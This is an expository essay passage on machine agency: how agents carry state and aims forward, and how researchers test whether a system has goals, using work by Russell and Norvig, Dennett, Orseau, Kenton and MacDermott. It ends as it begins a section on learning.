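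A clerk's numbering stamp has state but doesn't keep running. It prints 1 on the first document and 2 on the second, and after a year in a drawer it would print 3 on the next. Nothing happens inside it between presses, and it does nothing if the clerk misses a document.

A system can keep an aim without running continuously or having a record of its past. Suppose a manufacturer permanently sets a thermostat to twenty degrees. During a power cut, the thermostat stops working and the room cools to twelve. When the power returns, the thermostat has no record of the cut, but it turns the heater on until the room is back at twenty. It may be wrong to call this setting the thermostat's *aim*, but the setting lasted through the power cut.

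This setting survives because it is part of the hardware, whereas other aims exist only in memory. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes an automated taxi driving home, with a rule to buy fuel on the way unless the tank is at least half full. The taxi could be in the same place at the same time while heading somewhere else, so its destination must be part of its internal state. If a fault erased that state at the petrol station, the taxi would still run and its cameras would still show the road, but it would no longer be heading home.

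### Reflex agents and model-based agents

A simple reflex agent chooses each action from the current percept alone, as the vacuum cleaner does with its four-line rule. The textbook's other example is a taxi that brakes when the car in front does. If that car has a central brake light, a single frame of video shows whether it is braking. With the light arrangements on some older cars, one frame isn't always enough to tell, and a simple reflex taxi behind one of them would either brake continuously or never brake at all. A taxi that stores the previous frame can tell that the car is braking by detecting two red lights coming on together.

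Changing lanes requires more memory. The 1995 version of *Intelligent Agents* points out that a driver who isn't looking in the mirror has the same view whether or not there is a car in the next lane. The safe action is different in the two cases.

A model-based reflex agent keeps an internal state that covers things it can't currently sense. To update that state, it needs a model of how the world changes by itself (an overtaking car will usually be closer than it was a moment ago) and of how its own actions change the world (turning the wheel clockwise turns the car to the right). *Agents*, a set of lecture notes on the 2022 edition of the textbook, calls this the transition model and adds a sensor model, which describes how the state of the world shows up in the percepts. The agent still follows fixed rules, but it applies them to its estimate of the situation and not just to the latest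 percept.

Sutton and Barto (2018), in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, write the updating step as a function, here in lower-case letters:

s(t+1) = u(s(t), a(t), o(t+1))

In this formula, s(t) is the agent's internal state at time t, a(t) is the action it takes, and o(t+1) is the percept that follows. The function u combines them into the next state, and the designer supplies the first state, s(0). The formula has to include the action because the same percept can mean different things after different actions. For example, a taxi that sees an empty street would infer a different location after a left turn than after a right turn.

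The state is supposed to replace the full history of actions and percepts. It does so perfectly if it has the Markov property, which means that any two histories leading to the same state give the same probabilities for the next percept after any given action. An agent could achieve this by storing its whole history, with u adding the latest action and percept to the list. But the list would keep growing, and the agent would never be in the same state twice, so it could not look up what had worked there before. At the other extreme, the state is just the latest percept, s(t) = o(t), which gives a simple reflex agent. A compromise is to keep the last few percepts and actions, as the taxi does with its stored frame. Sutton and Barto warn that small errors in predicting the next step can lead to much larger errors in long-term predictions.

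### A vacuum cleaner that cannot sense its location

*Intelligent Agents* shows the value of a small amount of memory by removing the location sensor from the two-square vacuum cleaner. The robot can then sense only whether its current square is dirty or clean. It should suck when the square is dirty, but a clean square doesn't indicate which way to go.

Suppose the rule is to move left whenever the square is clean. If the robot starts in the right-hand square, its first move takes it to the left-hand one. If it starts in the left-hand square, it pushes against the wall, senses that the square is still clean, and keeps pushing forever, however dirty the other square becomes. A rule of always moving right fails in the same way when the robot starts in the right-hand square.

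The robot can escape by flipping a coin to choose its direction. Each flip has a one in two chance of being right, so the average number of moves it needs to reach the other square is

1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ⅛ + … = 2

There is no upper limit, though. About once in a thousand attempts, the robot will still be in the same square after ten moves.

The robot does better if it stores one bit, the direction of its next move, and reverses that direction after every move. If the first move is in the wrong direction, the second is in the right one, so the robot always reaches the other square within two moves. In the formula, u copies the new dirt reading into the state, reverses the direction if the last action was a move, and leaves the direction unchanged if the last action was to suck.

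The bit also records the robot's location. After any move to the left, the robot is in the left-hand square, whether it travelled there or was there already. So from the first move onwards, "go right next" also means "now on the left", and the bit replaces the missing sensor. The robot updates the bit using only its own commands. *Agents Modeling the World*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, describes this as a general method and notes that a model of the world can be useful even if it is incomplete and inaccurate. This robot's model becomes inaccurate if someone moves the robot to the other square. The robot then wastes one move against the wall, and the bit is correct again.

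Memory therefore matters when the current percept leaves out something that the choice depends on. If the robot gets its location sensor back, the bit adds nothing. The performance measure also affects what the choice depends on. If the score counts only clean squares, a robot without memory loses nothing by shuttling between two clean squares. If the score also counts electricity, and dirt never returns, the robot should stop once both squares are clean. To do that, it needs a record of having cleaned the other square, because its sensors show only the one it is on.

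### The payroll program

Franklin and Graesser argue that a payroll program is not an agent, for two reasons. Its output would not normally affect its later input, since paying this month's salaries doesn't change the hours on next month's timesheets. It also "runs once and then goes into a coma". They think that one or both of these reasons exclude most ordinary programs. A software agent, by contrast, typically keeps running once someone has started it, and doesn't need anyone to supply its input or use its output.

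The point about the coma is weaker than it looks, because the skeleton shared by all the agent programs in Russell and Norvig's book, given in their 1995 chapter, also runs once and stops. Each call delivers one percept. The program updates its memory, chooses an action, then records and returns it. Only the memory lasts until the next call. The agent keeps going because the machine calls the program repeatedly, so this test, like the one for a closed loop, applies to the installed system.

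While discussing another definition, Franklin and Graesser ask about a payroll program that starts itself on a certain day each month. It would wait a month between runs, while a digital thermostat might wait a minute between readings. It is hard to see why the length of the wait should decide whether something is an agent.

Franklin and Graesser's claim that a payroll program's output doesn't affect its later input can also fail. Suppose the program saves each employee's total pay for the year in a file and reads the file the following month to work out the tax. If the file is outside the system's boundary, the program's output now affects its later input, and if the file is inside, the program has state. Franklin and Graesser accept databases and file systems as environments for software agents, so the file seems to qualify even though it holds only the program's own figures. A payroll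 program that starts itself and keeps running totals therefore seems to pass both tests. Anyone who still denies that it is an agent probably has to argue that it has no agenda of its own.

### Pausing, resetting and copying

Definitions of agency give criteria for being an agent, but not for whether an agent at one time is the same agent as one at another time. This is a problem for programs because people can stop, erase and duplicate them.

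Pausing a program stops the process but leaves its state intact. If a technician saves the state and loads it a week later, the program will respond to a given percept just as it would have without the break. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that moves through a computer's file system compressing and backing up files, and puts itself to sleep when the computer is busy. They call Sumpy an agent without saying whether it remains one while asleep. They do say that a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark, so on their view a system can stop being an agent without any change inside it. But even if Sumpy is not an agent while it sleeps, there seems to be no reason to call it a *different* agent when it wakes, since it has the same program, state and tasks. The main problem with a pause is that the world keeps changing. If someone paused a self-driving taxi in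 traffic and restarted it an hour later, its internal state would describe cars that had long since left.

Resetting a program returns its state to s(0). A thermostat that is a simple reflex agent has no stored state to lose. The location-blind vacuum cleaner loses one bit and wastes at most one move as a result, while the taxi loses its destination. A reset leaves the machine, its rule and any aim the designer built in unchanged, but the system's earlier experience no longer influences what it does. Whether it is still the same agent depends on whether we identify the agent with the machine or with what it had stored.

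Copying produces two programs with the same rule and state. If they control robots in different rooms, they will receive different percepts and their states will soon diverge. One could be cleaning while the other is switched off, so they aren't identical to each other and can't both be identical to the original agent. We could say that the original is the one on the old hardware, but the other has the same stored information and aim. For most purposes we don't have to choose. To predict what either robot will do, we need its rule and its present state, wherever they came from. If the robots are agents at all, there are presumably two of them, because each affects its own later percepts.

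The game player raises a similar question because its game keeps restarting. During a game it may need a few recent screens, since a single screen of Breakout doesn't show which way the ball is moving. When the game ends, the environment returns to its starting state and those screens become useless, but the player keeps its learned values, which are estimates of how much reward its moves will bring.

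The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* calls each game in a chess tournament an episode, because the moves in one game mostly don't affect performance in the next. A chess player remains the same player across these episodes, and the game player should too, provided its boundary includes the part that learns. Restarting the game resets the environment but not the player, which would be reset by erasing its learned values. If we instead drew the boundary around the rule it follows during a single game, each game might involve a slightly different agent.

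A program's learned values can also change in ways that lose what it learned earlier. Sutton and Barto note that in deep learning, which trains large networks of adjustable numbers, new learning tends to replace old learning. A program that learns a second game may get worse at the first, even though it has run continuously and nobody has erased anything.

### Which kind of persistence each definition needs

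The broadest definitions don't require any of these kinds of persistence. *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, a chapter from an earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, includes a lamp in its list of possible agents, and an ordinary lamp carries no information forward.

Franklin and Graesser's survey of definitions includes one from 1994 by Smith, Cypher and Spohrer, who worked at Apple on a system called KidSim. They define an agent as "a persistent software entity dedicated to a specific purpose". Franklin and Graesser welcome the explicit requirement of persistence as new and important. But KidSim's designers explain "persistent" by saying that agents, unlike subroutines, have their own agendas, which has more to do with keeping an aim than with running for a long time.

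Most of the entries below are inferences from the wording of the definitions.

| Definition | Must keep running | Must carry information forward | Must keep an aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poole and Mackworth | No | No | No |
| Russell and Norvig, broad definition | No | No | No |
| *What Is AI?*, longer list | Yes | Yes, if adapting means changing with experience | Yes, in order to pursue goals |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Not stated | Yes, since agents have some control over their internal state | Yes, since agents show goal-directed behaviour |
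| KidSim | Probably | Not stated | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | No | Yes |

Franklin and Graesser don't require memory because they explicitly allow agents that act without consulting an internal model. None of these definitions requires self-maintenance, the stronger kind of persistence in which a system keeps itself in existence, as a living cell does.

A tester can watch a system to see whether it keeps running, and can give it the same percept after different histories to see whether it uses stored information. Checking whether it keeps an aim is harder. A thermostat brings a room back to twenty degrees after a power cut, but a pendulum also returns to rest after a push, and few people would say the pendulum had kept an aim.

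## Telling a goal from a mere effect

A useful test for goals has to separate the outcomes a system pursues from the ones it merely produces, because any outcome can be described as a goal. A pendulum ends up at the lowest point of its swing, so we could say that it aims for that point. Abel and colleagues note that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to twenty degrees could have the goal of doing so. A rock could have the goal of rolling down a hill. If these count as goals, then everything has goals, and we learn nothing about a machine by saying it has one.

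### Goals that designers build in

Telling a goal from a mere effect looks easy in some programs, because the designer has written the goal into them. Russell and Norvig describe two such designs in their chapter *Intelligent Agents*. One is the goal-based agent, which stores a description of the situation it should reach and uses a model of the world to work out which actions lead there. An automated taxi that works this way has to store its destination, and it chooses its turns to get there. A designer could instead give a reflex taxi a fixed rule for every junction on the way to the airport, but it would need a whole new set of rules to reach the station, whereas the goal-based taxi would need only a new destination.

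A goal only divides outcomes into successes and failures, and several routes may succeed. A utility-based agent has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. When an action could lead to several outcomes, the agent weights each one by its probability and picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, the sum runs over its possible outcomes o, and U(o) is the utility of each. Suppose the motorway takes 30 minutes nine times out of ten and 90 minutes otherwise, while the back streets always take 40. If each minute lowers utility by one, the motorway scores −36 and the back streets −40, so the taxi takes the motorway. If utility is instead 1 for catching a train that leaves in 45 minutes and 0 for missing it, the motorway scores 0.9 and the back streets 1, so the taxi takes the back streets. Both routes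 reach the station, so the goal of reaching it would not be enough to determine the choice in either case.

These designs describe how a program works inside, so they only help a tester who can read the program. A program can also behave as if it had a goal without storing one. The two-square vacuum cleaner follows four fixed lines, but a robot that stored the goal of two clean squares could make many of the same moves. Finding a stored goal isn't enough to show that a program pursues it either, since a programmer can name a variable "goal" even if no other part of the program ever reads it.

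### The designer's purpose, the training objective and the tracked outcome

People use "the machine's goal" to mean three different things. The designer's purpose is what the builder wanted the machine for. The training objective is the quantity that a learning procedure adjusted the machine to increase or reduce. The tracked outcome is what the machine's behaviour reliably brings about even when circumstances change.

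The thermostat's designer wanted people to be comfortable. Nobody trained the thermostat, so it has no training objective. It tracks the temperature at its own sensor. If someone puts a candle under the sensor, the heater stays off while the rest of the room gets cold.

The outcome that a learning machine tracks can differ from its training objective without anyone noticing. Suppose a game gives a point for reaching a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. A program that learns to run to the right will get every point, and so will one that learns to look for the coin. If someone then moves the coin to the middle and the program runs past it, its behaviour was tracking the right-hand end, which was not part of the training objective.

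The image classifier shows that a machine can have a training objective without tracking an outcome. Its builders adjusted it to make fewer errors on labelled pictures, but the finished program doesn't count errors, and in normal use the labels it produces don't affect which pictures it receives next.

A machine's behaviour can track a goal that someone else chose, just as an employee's work can have an aim when the employer chose the task. A common complaint is that a machine can't have goals because they all belong to the people who built it or use it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) dismisses this as "an old reflex", though the complaint is often right about where the goals came from. *Agents*, a section of an earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, notes that an agent's preferences are often its designer's, although people can also supply them while the system is running, as when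 they turn a thermostat's dial.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning methods start from a system's behaviour and search for the reward that the behaviour would maximise. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), one of the field's founding papers, characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, because under it every policy earns a total of zero and none does better than any other.

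The general condition shows how much freedom is left. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives it, a policy is optimal when, in every state s, the action it chooses, π(s), leads to a future at least as good as any other action a would:

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here the state is the situation of the environment, s′ is the next state, and V(s′) is the expected total reward from following the policy from s′ onward, with later rewards usually counting for less. If all rewards are zero, every V is zero and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. Multiplying every reward by ten also leaves the condition true, so we can't infer the scale of a reward from behaviour either.

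The zero reward is easy to dismiss because it makes every action equally good and so predicts nothing. It is harder to dismiss a reward that gives a system one point whenever it does what it actually does, and no points otherwise. If the system's behaviour has no randomness, that behaviour is the only optimal one, and the reward predicts it perfectly. This works for the rock as well as for the game player, but only because we copied the behaviour into the reward, which required knowing it already.

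Abel and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot identify a system's reward from its behaviour unless they intervene on the system, and that they have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple rewards, to choose among the candidates. A tester can therefore penalise goals that merely restate the behaviour, or change the circumstances and see what the system does next.

### Dennett's intentional stance

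The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know of the thing's materials. In the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, so we can expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set without knowing what is inside it. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true.

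*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples from Dennett. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path, while Newton's laws give the path directly. For a game-playing computer, a goal is the better description. The paper considers the part of AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, that picks moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts a lot. The thermostat falls in between, because "heat if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. Dennett thought the thermostat was the simplest artefact that could support the intentional stance.

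A goal must be a state that the system keeps seeking out or maintaining, which excludes trivial goals. As Dung points out in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, we learn nothing more about a pocket calculator by saying that it has the goal of calculating correctly, because it has no such state.

But how useful a description is depends on who uses it. Someone with a chess program's full code and a fast enough computer gains nothing from talk of goals, and a being who could calculate the path of every atom would never need it, even to describe people. It would be strange if a chess program lost its goals whenever somebody understood it well enough.

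Dennett replied in 1991 that the stance picks out patterns in behaviour that exist whether or not anyone uses them. Dung takes the same view. Suppose two people write chess programs for quite different hardware. If an opponent leaves a queen undefended, both programs will capture it, and would probably still do so if a few distant pawns were on different squares. The being who tracks atoms would predict both captures, but as two unrelated physical events. It would miss what the programs have in common, which is a fact about the programs and not about the observer.

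I think this reply works against the claim that goals exist only in the observer's mind, but it leaves open how strong a pattern must be and which of several patterns counts as the goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that several intentional descriptions can predict a system equally well, so a measurement shows only how well the system fits the framework used to model it. Their point resembles the claim that agency depends on a frame. Even so, anyone can check how well a stated description predicts a machine's behaviour, and formal tests at least require the tester to state the description.

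### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a system as a *device* if they specify directly which outputs follow which inputs, and as an *agent* if they specify what it tries to maximise and derive the outputs from that. They start by giving the two descriptions equal probability, and then apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

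P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals considered. D is their probability if the system is a device, averaged over all the rules considered. The averaging penalises tailor-made explanations, because a rule that fits the behaviour perfectly gets only part of the starting probability, and the rest is spread over rules that don't.

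They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to what was in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ fixed rules. An agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and usually took a best move towards it, but could make mistakes. Each figure below is minus the natural logarithm of the path's probability under one of the descriptions, so a lower figure means a better fit.

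| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, if agents can change goals |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

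For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 means that the path is about 940 times as probable under the agent description. The roundabout path also counts as an agent's, so a system doesn't have to be good at reaching a goal to count as having one.

The last two rows show how much the results depend on the list of hypotheses. When Orseau and colleagues didn't allow agents to change goals midway, the agent figure for the fifth path rose from 30.30 to 92.14, and the device description became the better one, even though the triangle's movements were the same. Both explanations fitted the random path poorly. A third hypothesis, giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter, would have scored 138.6, better than either. The list may also have affected the wall-following result, since avoiding walls wasn't one of the four possible goals.

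A more general version of the test covers every rule that a computer could follow and gives shorter programs more weight. This creates a difficulty, because a program can contain a planner and a goal. Any agent can then be rewritten as a device by adding the planner, which lengthens the program by a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing computing time, but if the penalty for planning applies to devices and not to agents, everything may start to look like an agent. They propose correcting this with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. The verdict then depends partly on how the tester sets these penalties.

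### A worked case

An invented example shows what such a comparison can and can't establish. A dot sits on a grid with a target directly to its left. Only one of its four possible moves brings it closer. Under the agent hypothesis, the dot makes that move with probability 0.9. Under the rival hypothesis, it moves at random, so the probability is 0.25.

Suppose the dot makes five goalward moves in a row. Each is 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6 times as probable if the dot is an agent, so the likelihood ratio is

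3.6⁵ ≈ 605

If we first put the odds of an agent at 1 to 100, then after five moves they are 605 to 100, or about 6 to 1. That is a probability of about 86 percent.

But random movement was a weak rival hypothesis. Consider a device that follows the rule "always step towards the target", sending "left" when the target is on the left, "up" when it is above, and so on. If the device errs one time in ten, this hypothesis gives each move towards the target a probability of 0.9, the same as the agent hypothesis does. The likelihood ratio is now 1, so odds of 1 to 100 stay the same, even after a thousand more such moves.

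Suppose we swap two wires, so that the command "left" moves the dot right and "right" moves it left, and give the dot time to adjust. An agent should learn to send "right", so on the agent hypothesis each move toward the goal still has a probability of 0.9. The device keeps sending "left". It moves the dot toward the goal only when it sends "right" by mistake, which has a probability of one in thirty if its mistakes are spread evenly over the other three commands. Each move toward the goal is therefore 27 times as probable on the agent hypothesis, and two such moves give a ratio of 729.

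The result is less clear if the dot moves away from the target after the swap. Whatever controls the dot might be a device, or it might be an agent that hasn't yet found out what the commands now do. Someone could also argue that a system that passes the test is just a device with a better rule, "send whichever command has recently brought the target closer". But a device that follows this rule adjusts its commands to get a certain outcome, which is most of what people mean by pursuing a goal.

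### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The paper contrasts a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe with a firm that sets a price to maximise its profit. The rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider, but the firm would probably charge a different price if customers reacted differently to prices and the firm knew it.

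They object that Orseau and colleagues' approach considers only what a system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent because the rock's behavior is optimal by accident. They also object that the approach has trouble with very simple choices. If a system chooses once between two options, any description of the choice is already so short that describing it by its goal can't make it shorter.

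Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

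and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. Now make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the way it chose only a quarter of the time. Trying to go right then gives

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

so the mouse should try to go left. If it has had the chance to learn about the ice and changes its choice, the choice depended on what the action would lead to.

The test can also reveal the mouse's goal. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's final position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, it valued its position only as a way to get cheese. The full procedure changes one part of the situation at a time, holds the rest fixed, and records which changes alter the system's decision rule. Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals, but only under strong assumptions.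 For example, every agent must make the best possible choice in every situation and be able to respond to each change the experimenter makes.

Kenton and colleagues apply the procedure to examples on paper, not to running systems. One example is a system that recommends online content. Earlier researchers had suggested training it on clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, and argued that it would then have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that this depends on how the model is built. If the designers fit it to past users' clicks, a change in how recommendations affect opinions would change the model's predictions, and therefore the recommendations. So the recommender could still influence people in a goal-directed way, which the original diagram did not show.

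The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold, and the room would get colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and the process that created it as a single agent. They say the same of a program trained by reward, where the training process adapts but the finished policy usually doesn't. The vacuum cleaner fails too. If its left and right motors were reversed, it would push against the wall of a clean square as long as the square stayed clean. The game player passes because its boundary includes the part that learns.

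Awkwardly, this definition implies that the game player stops being an agent if someone switches off its learning, though it may play the next game exactly as it would have anyway. One could accept this and say that a goal belongs to whatever process would correct the behaviour if it stopped working. The definition also doesn't specify how many changes a system must adapt to. A mouse may learn about ice but never about a cheese dispenser that responds to the phase of the moon, and presumably every real animal has similar limits.

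### Scoring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) wanted a measure that comes in degrees and that people could compute in practice. They also found part of Kenton and colleagues' procedure arbitrary. It requires the modeller to label some variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as mechanisms. The modeller can draw essentially the same causal model with or without these labels, but the procedure finds an agent only in the version with them.

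Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It scores how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. To calculate it, we need to know what behaviour a goal predicts, and it would be too strict to predict perfect behaviour, since an incompetent agent can have a goal too. So MacDermott and colleagues take every possible level of success and, for each one, use the most random policy that achieves it. This is the "maximum entropy" in the name, and it avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and how well it does. For a single decision, these policies have the form

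P(d) = exp(β U(d)) / Σ exp(β U(d′))

where U(d) is the expected utility of option d and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β stands for how consistently the system pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. MEG uses whichever β predicts the system best:

MEG = average of [ln P(chosen action) − ln(1/n)]

with n the number of options.

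In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 percent of the time. The best β makes the formula predict exactly those proportions, and the average log probability is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

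They avoid the tailor-made reward by deciding in advance what the goal may be about, such as where the mouse ends up, and excluding the actions themselves. If goals could be about actions, every system without randomness would get the maximum score. They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) on a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row, where wind sometimes blows the agent upwards. One experiment made policies increasingly random. When the test searched over possible goals instead of specifying one, the score fell from 26.1 with 10 percent random moves to 2.9 at 50 percent and 0.09 at 90 percent. Another experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The score for the specified goal dropped from 37.8 to 18.9, because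 more policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score from the search stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal than the specified one predicted it better.

These are small experiments, and the search can miss the best goal. With one goal square, the best goal it found scored only 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the goal the researchers specified. Calculating MEG also requires running many policies in the environment, which may be impractical for anything large.

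A deeper limitation is that MEG compares a goal only with randomness. In the invented case, this comparison corresponds to the ratio of 605, never to the ratio of 1. Suppose a thermostat finds the room too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and its goal is to bring the temperature closer to twenty degrees. It always makes the better of two choices, so it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. This score shows that the thermostat's behaviour suits an outcome well, but it can't show that the thermostat would look for another way to reach it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a goal can predict behaviour well in the conditions they measured and fail elsewhere, as with the game player and its coin. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to later work.

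### Cheese, stones and black holes

MEG seems to cope with the odd cases that Rajcic and Søgaard raise against it. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. A stone that craves cheese but can't move raises the same problem. In a further case, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. In each case every policy earns the same utility, so the only prediction left is random choice, and MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally directed at the missing cheese. But MEG measures evidence, and a score of zero for every behaviour means only that the maze provides none.

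Their objection about precision is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player might want to win the match, or to win it within an hour. Experiments can separate some of these goals, for instance by offering the mouse bread, but one can always add a condition to the goal that no experiment has tested. MacDermott and colleagues prove a related result themselves. If an action affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the system scores at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. The measure therefore can't show that the distant outcome is the system's only goal.

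We should therefore ascribe goals only as precisely as the tests allow. This limit is a problem for identifying a machine's exact goal, but less of a problem for deciding whether it has one. We can be confident that a mouse is after food without knowing which cheese it prefers.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we could do better by looking inside the system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to identify a network's task from its internal numbers. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that many different arrangements can implement the same goal, so the goal leaves no recognisable trace. The result is weak evidence for this conclusion, because the networks only sorted points into two groups. Like the image classifier, they didn't act on anything, so it's not obvious that they had goals.

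More recent work hasn't replaced these tests. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases what it calls functional agency on Kenton and colleagues' definition. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines an agent as a policy that takes a goal as input and whose success rate stays within a set limit of the best possible agent's, for all goals up to a certain depth. This measures competence at assigned goals, so it doesn't help find a goal that nobody has stated. Researchers have also begun to measure goal-directedness in language models. *Math for AI safety* (September 2026) still treats a mathematical definition of "goal" as something to be found, and compares two candidates, one that represents a goal as a utility function and another that uses a probability distribution.

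### Goals and habits

Psychologists have a similar problem with animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may press it because it wants the food, or because pressing has become a habit. As Dung explains, goal-directed control chooses an action by combining separate representations of how valuable each outcome is and which actions lead to which outcomes. Habitual control stores only the value of the actions themselves. A rat pressing from habit has learned that pressing the lever is good, but what guides its pressing doesn't represent the food.

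Suppose the left lever gives pellets, which are worth 8 to the rat, and the right lever gives sugar water, which is worth 5. Under habitual control, the rat stores "left 8, right 5". Under goal-directed control, it stores "left gives pellets, right gives sugar water" and, separately, "pellets 8, sugar water 5". It presses the left lever either way, so watching it won't reveal which kind of control it is using.

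The devaluation test distinguishes goal-directed control from habit. Away from the levers, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats them. The rat then returns to the levers, which now deliver nothing, so it can't learn from new rewards that pressing left has become less worthwhile. A rat under goal-directed control now values pellets at 0 and switches to the right lever at once. A rat under habitual control still has the stored value "left 8" and keeps pressing left. In classic experiments, rats with moderate training tended to stop, while rats with much longer training often persisted.

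Dung compares goal-directed and habitual control to two kinds of reinforcement learning. Some programs learn a model of what their actions lead to and plan with it, while others learn only the values of their actions. The game player described so far is of the second kind. If breaking red bricks lost the player a point instead of earning one, it would keep breaking them until enough losses had changed its stored values. It passes Kenton and colleagues' test, which gives a system time to adapt, but it would fail a devaluation test, which doesn't. The part of AlphaGo that picks moves without looking ahead would also fail, because it would keep playing the same moves if the rules changed so that the winner became the loser, even though "it wants to win" was the best short description of it. Dung still counts habitual control as showing preferences, and treats goal-directed control as a more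 demanding level of the same thing.

The thermostat does surprisingly well on part of this test. If its owner turns the dial from twenty degrees to fifteen, its behaviour changes immediately, with no new experience, because it stores the setting separately from the rule that uses it. But it has no record of what the heater does, so if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, it can't work out that a different action is now better.

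## Learning as improvement from experience

A heating thermostat connected to a cooler keeps making a cold room colder, because nothing that happens to it can change its rule. A machine that could learn might eventually stop doing this. But the change counts as learning only if the new behaviour is better than the old by some standard.

The most widely used definition of machine learning requires the tester to state how improvement is measured. Mitchell (1997), in the lecture slides for his textbook *Machine Learning*, defines learning as improving with experience at some task. In the full version, which Riddle (1998) reproduces in her course notes, a program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if "its performance at tasks in T, as measured by P ...". In Mitchell's example, T is playing checkers (draughts), P is the percentage of games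 won in a world tournament, and E is the program's practice against itself. He asks whether such practice is representative of the goal, since a program could get better at beating itself without getting better at beating other opponents.

Mitchell's definition applies to any program, whereas the AI textbooks define learning as something agents do. Poole and Mackworth define it as an agent's ability to improve its behaviour through experience. *Learning Issues*, a section of their textbook, gives new skills, more accurate predictions and greater speed as examples of improvement. In the later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig describe learning as changing an agent's components to agree better with the available feedback, so that the agent performs better overall. The learners in these books are agents because the books treat AI as the design of agents, which gives no reason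 to think that everything that learns must be an agent.

### Samuel's checkers player

Mitchell's example has a real predecessor in the checkers program Arthur Samuel wrote for IBM's early computers. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, a page that quotes Jonathan Schaeffer's history of computer checkers, describes the program as easily able to beat novices. The program appeared on television in February 1956. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) described two ways it could learn.

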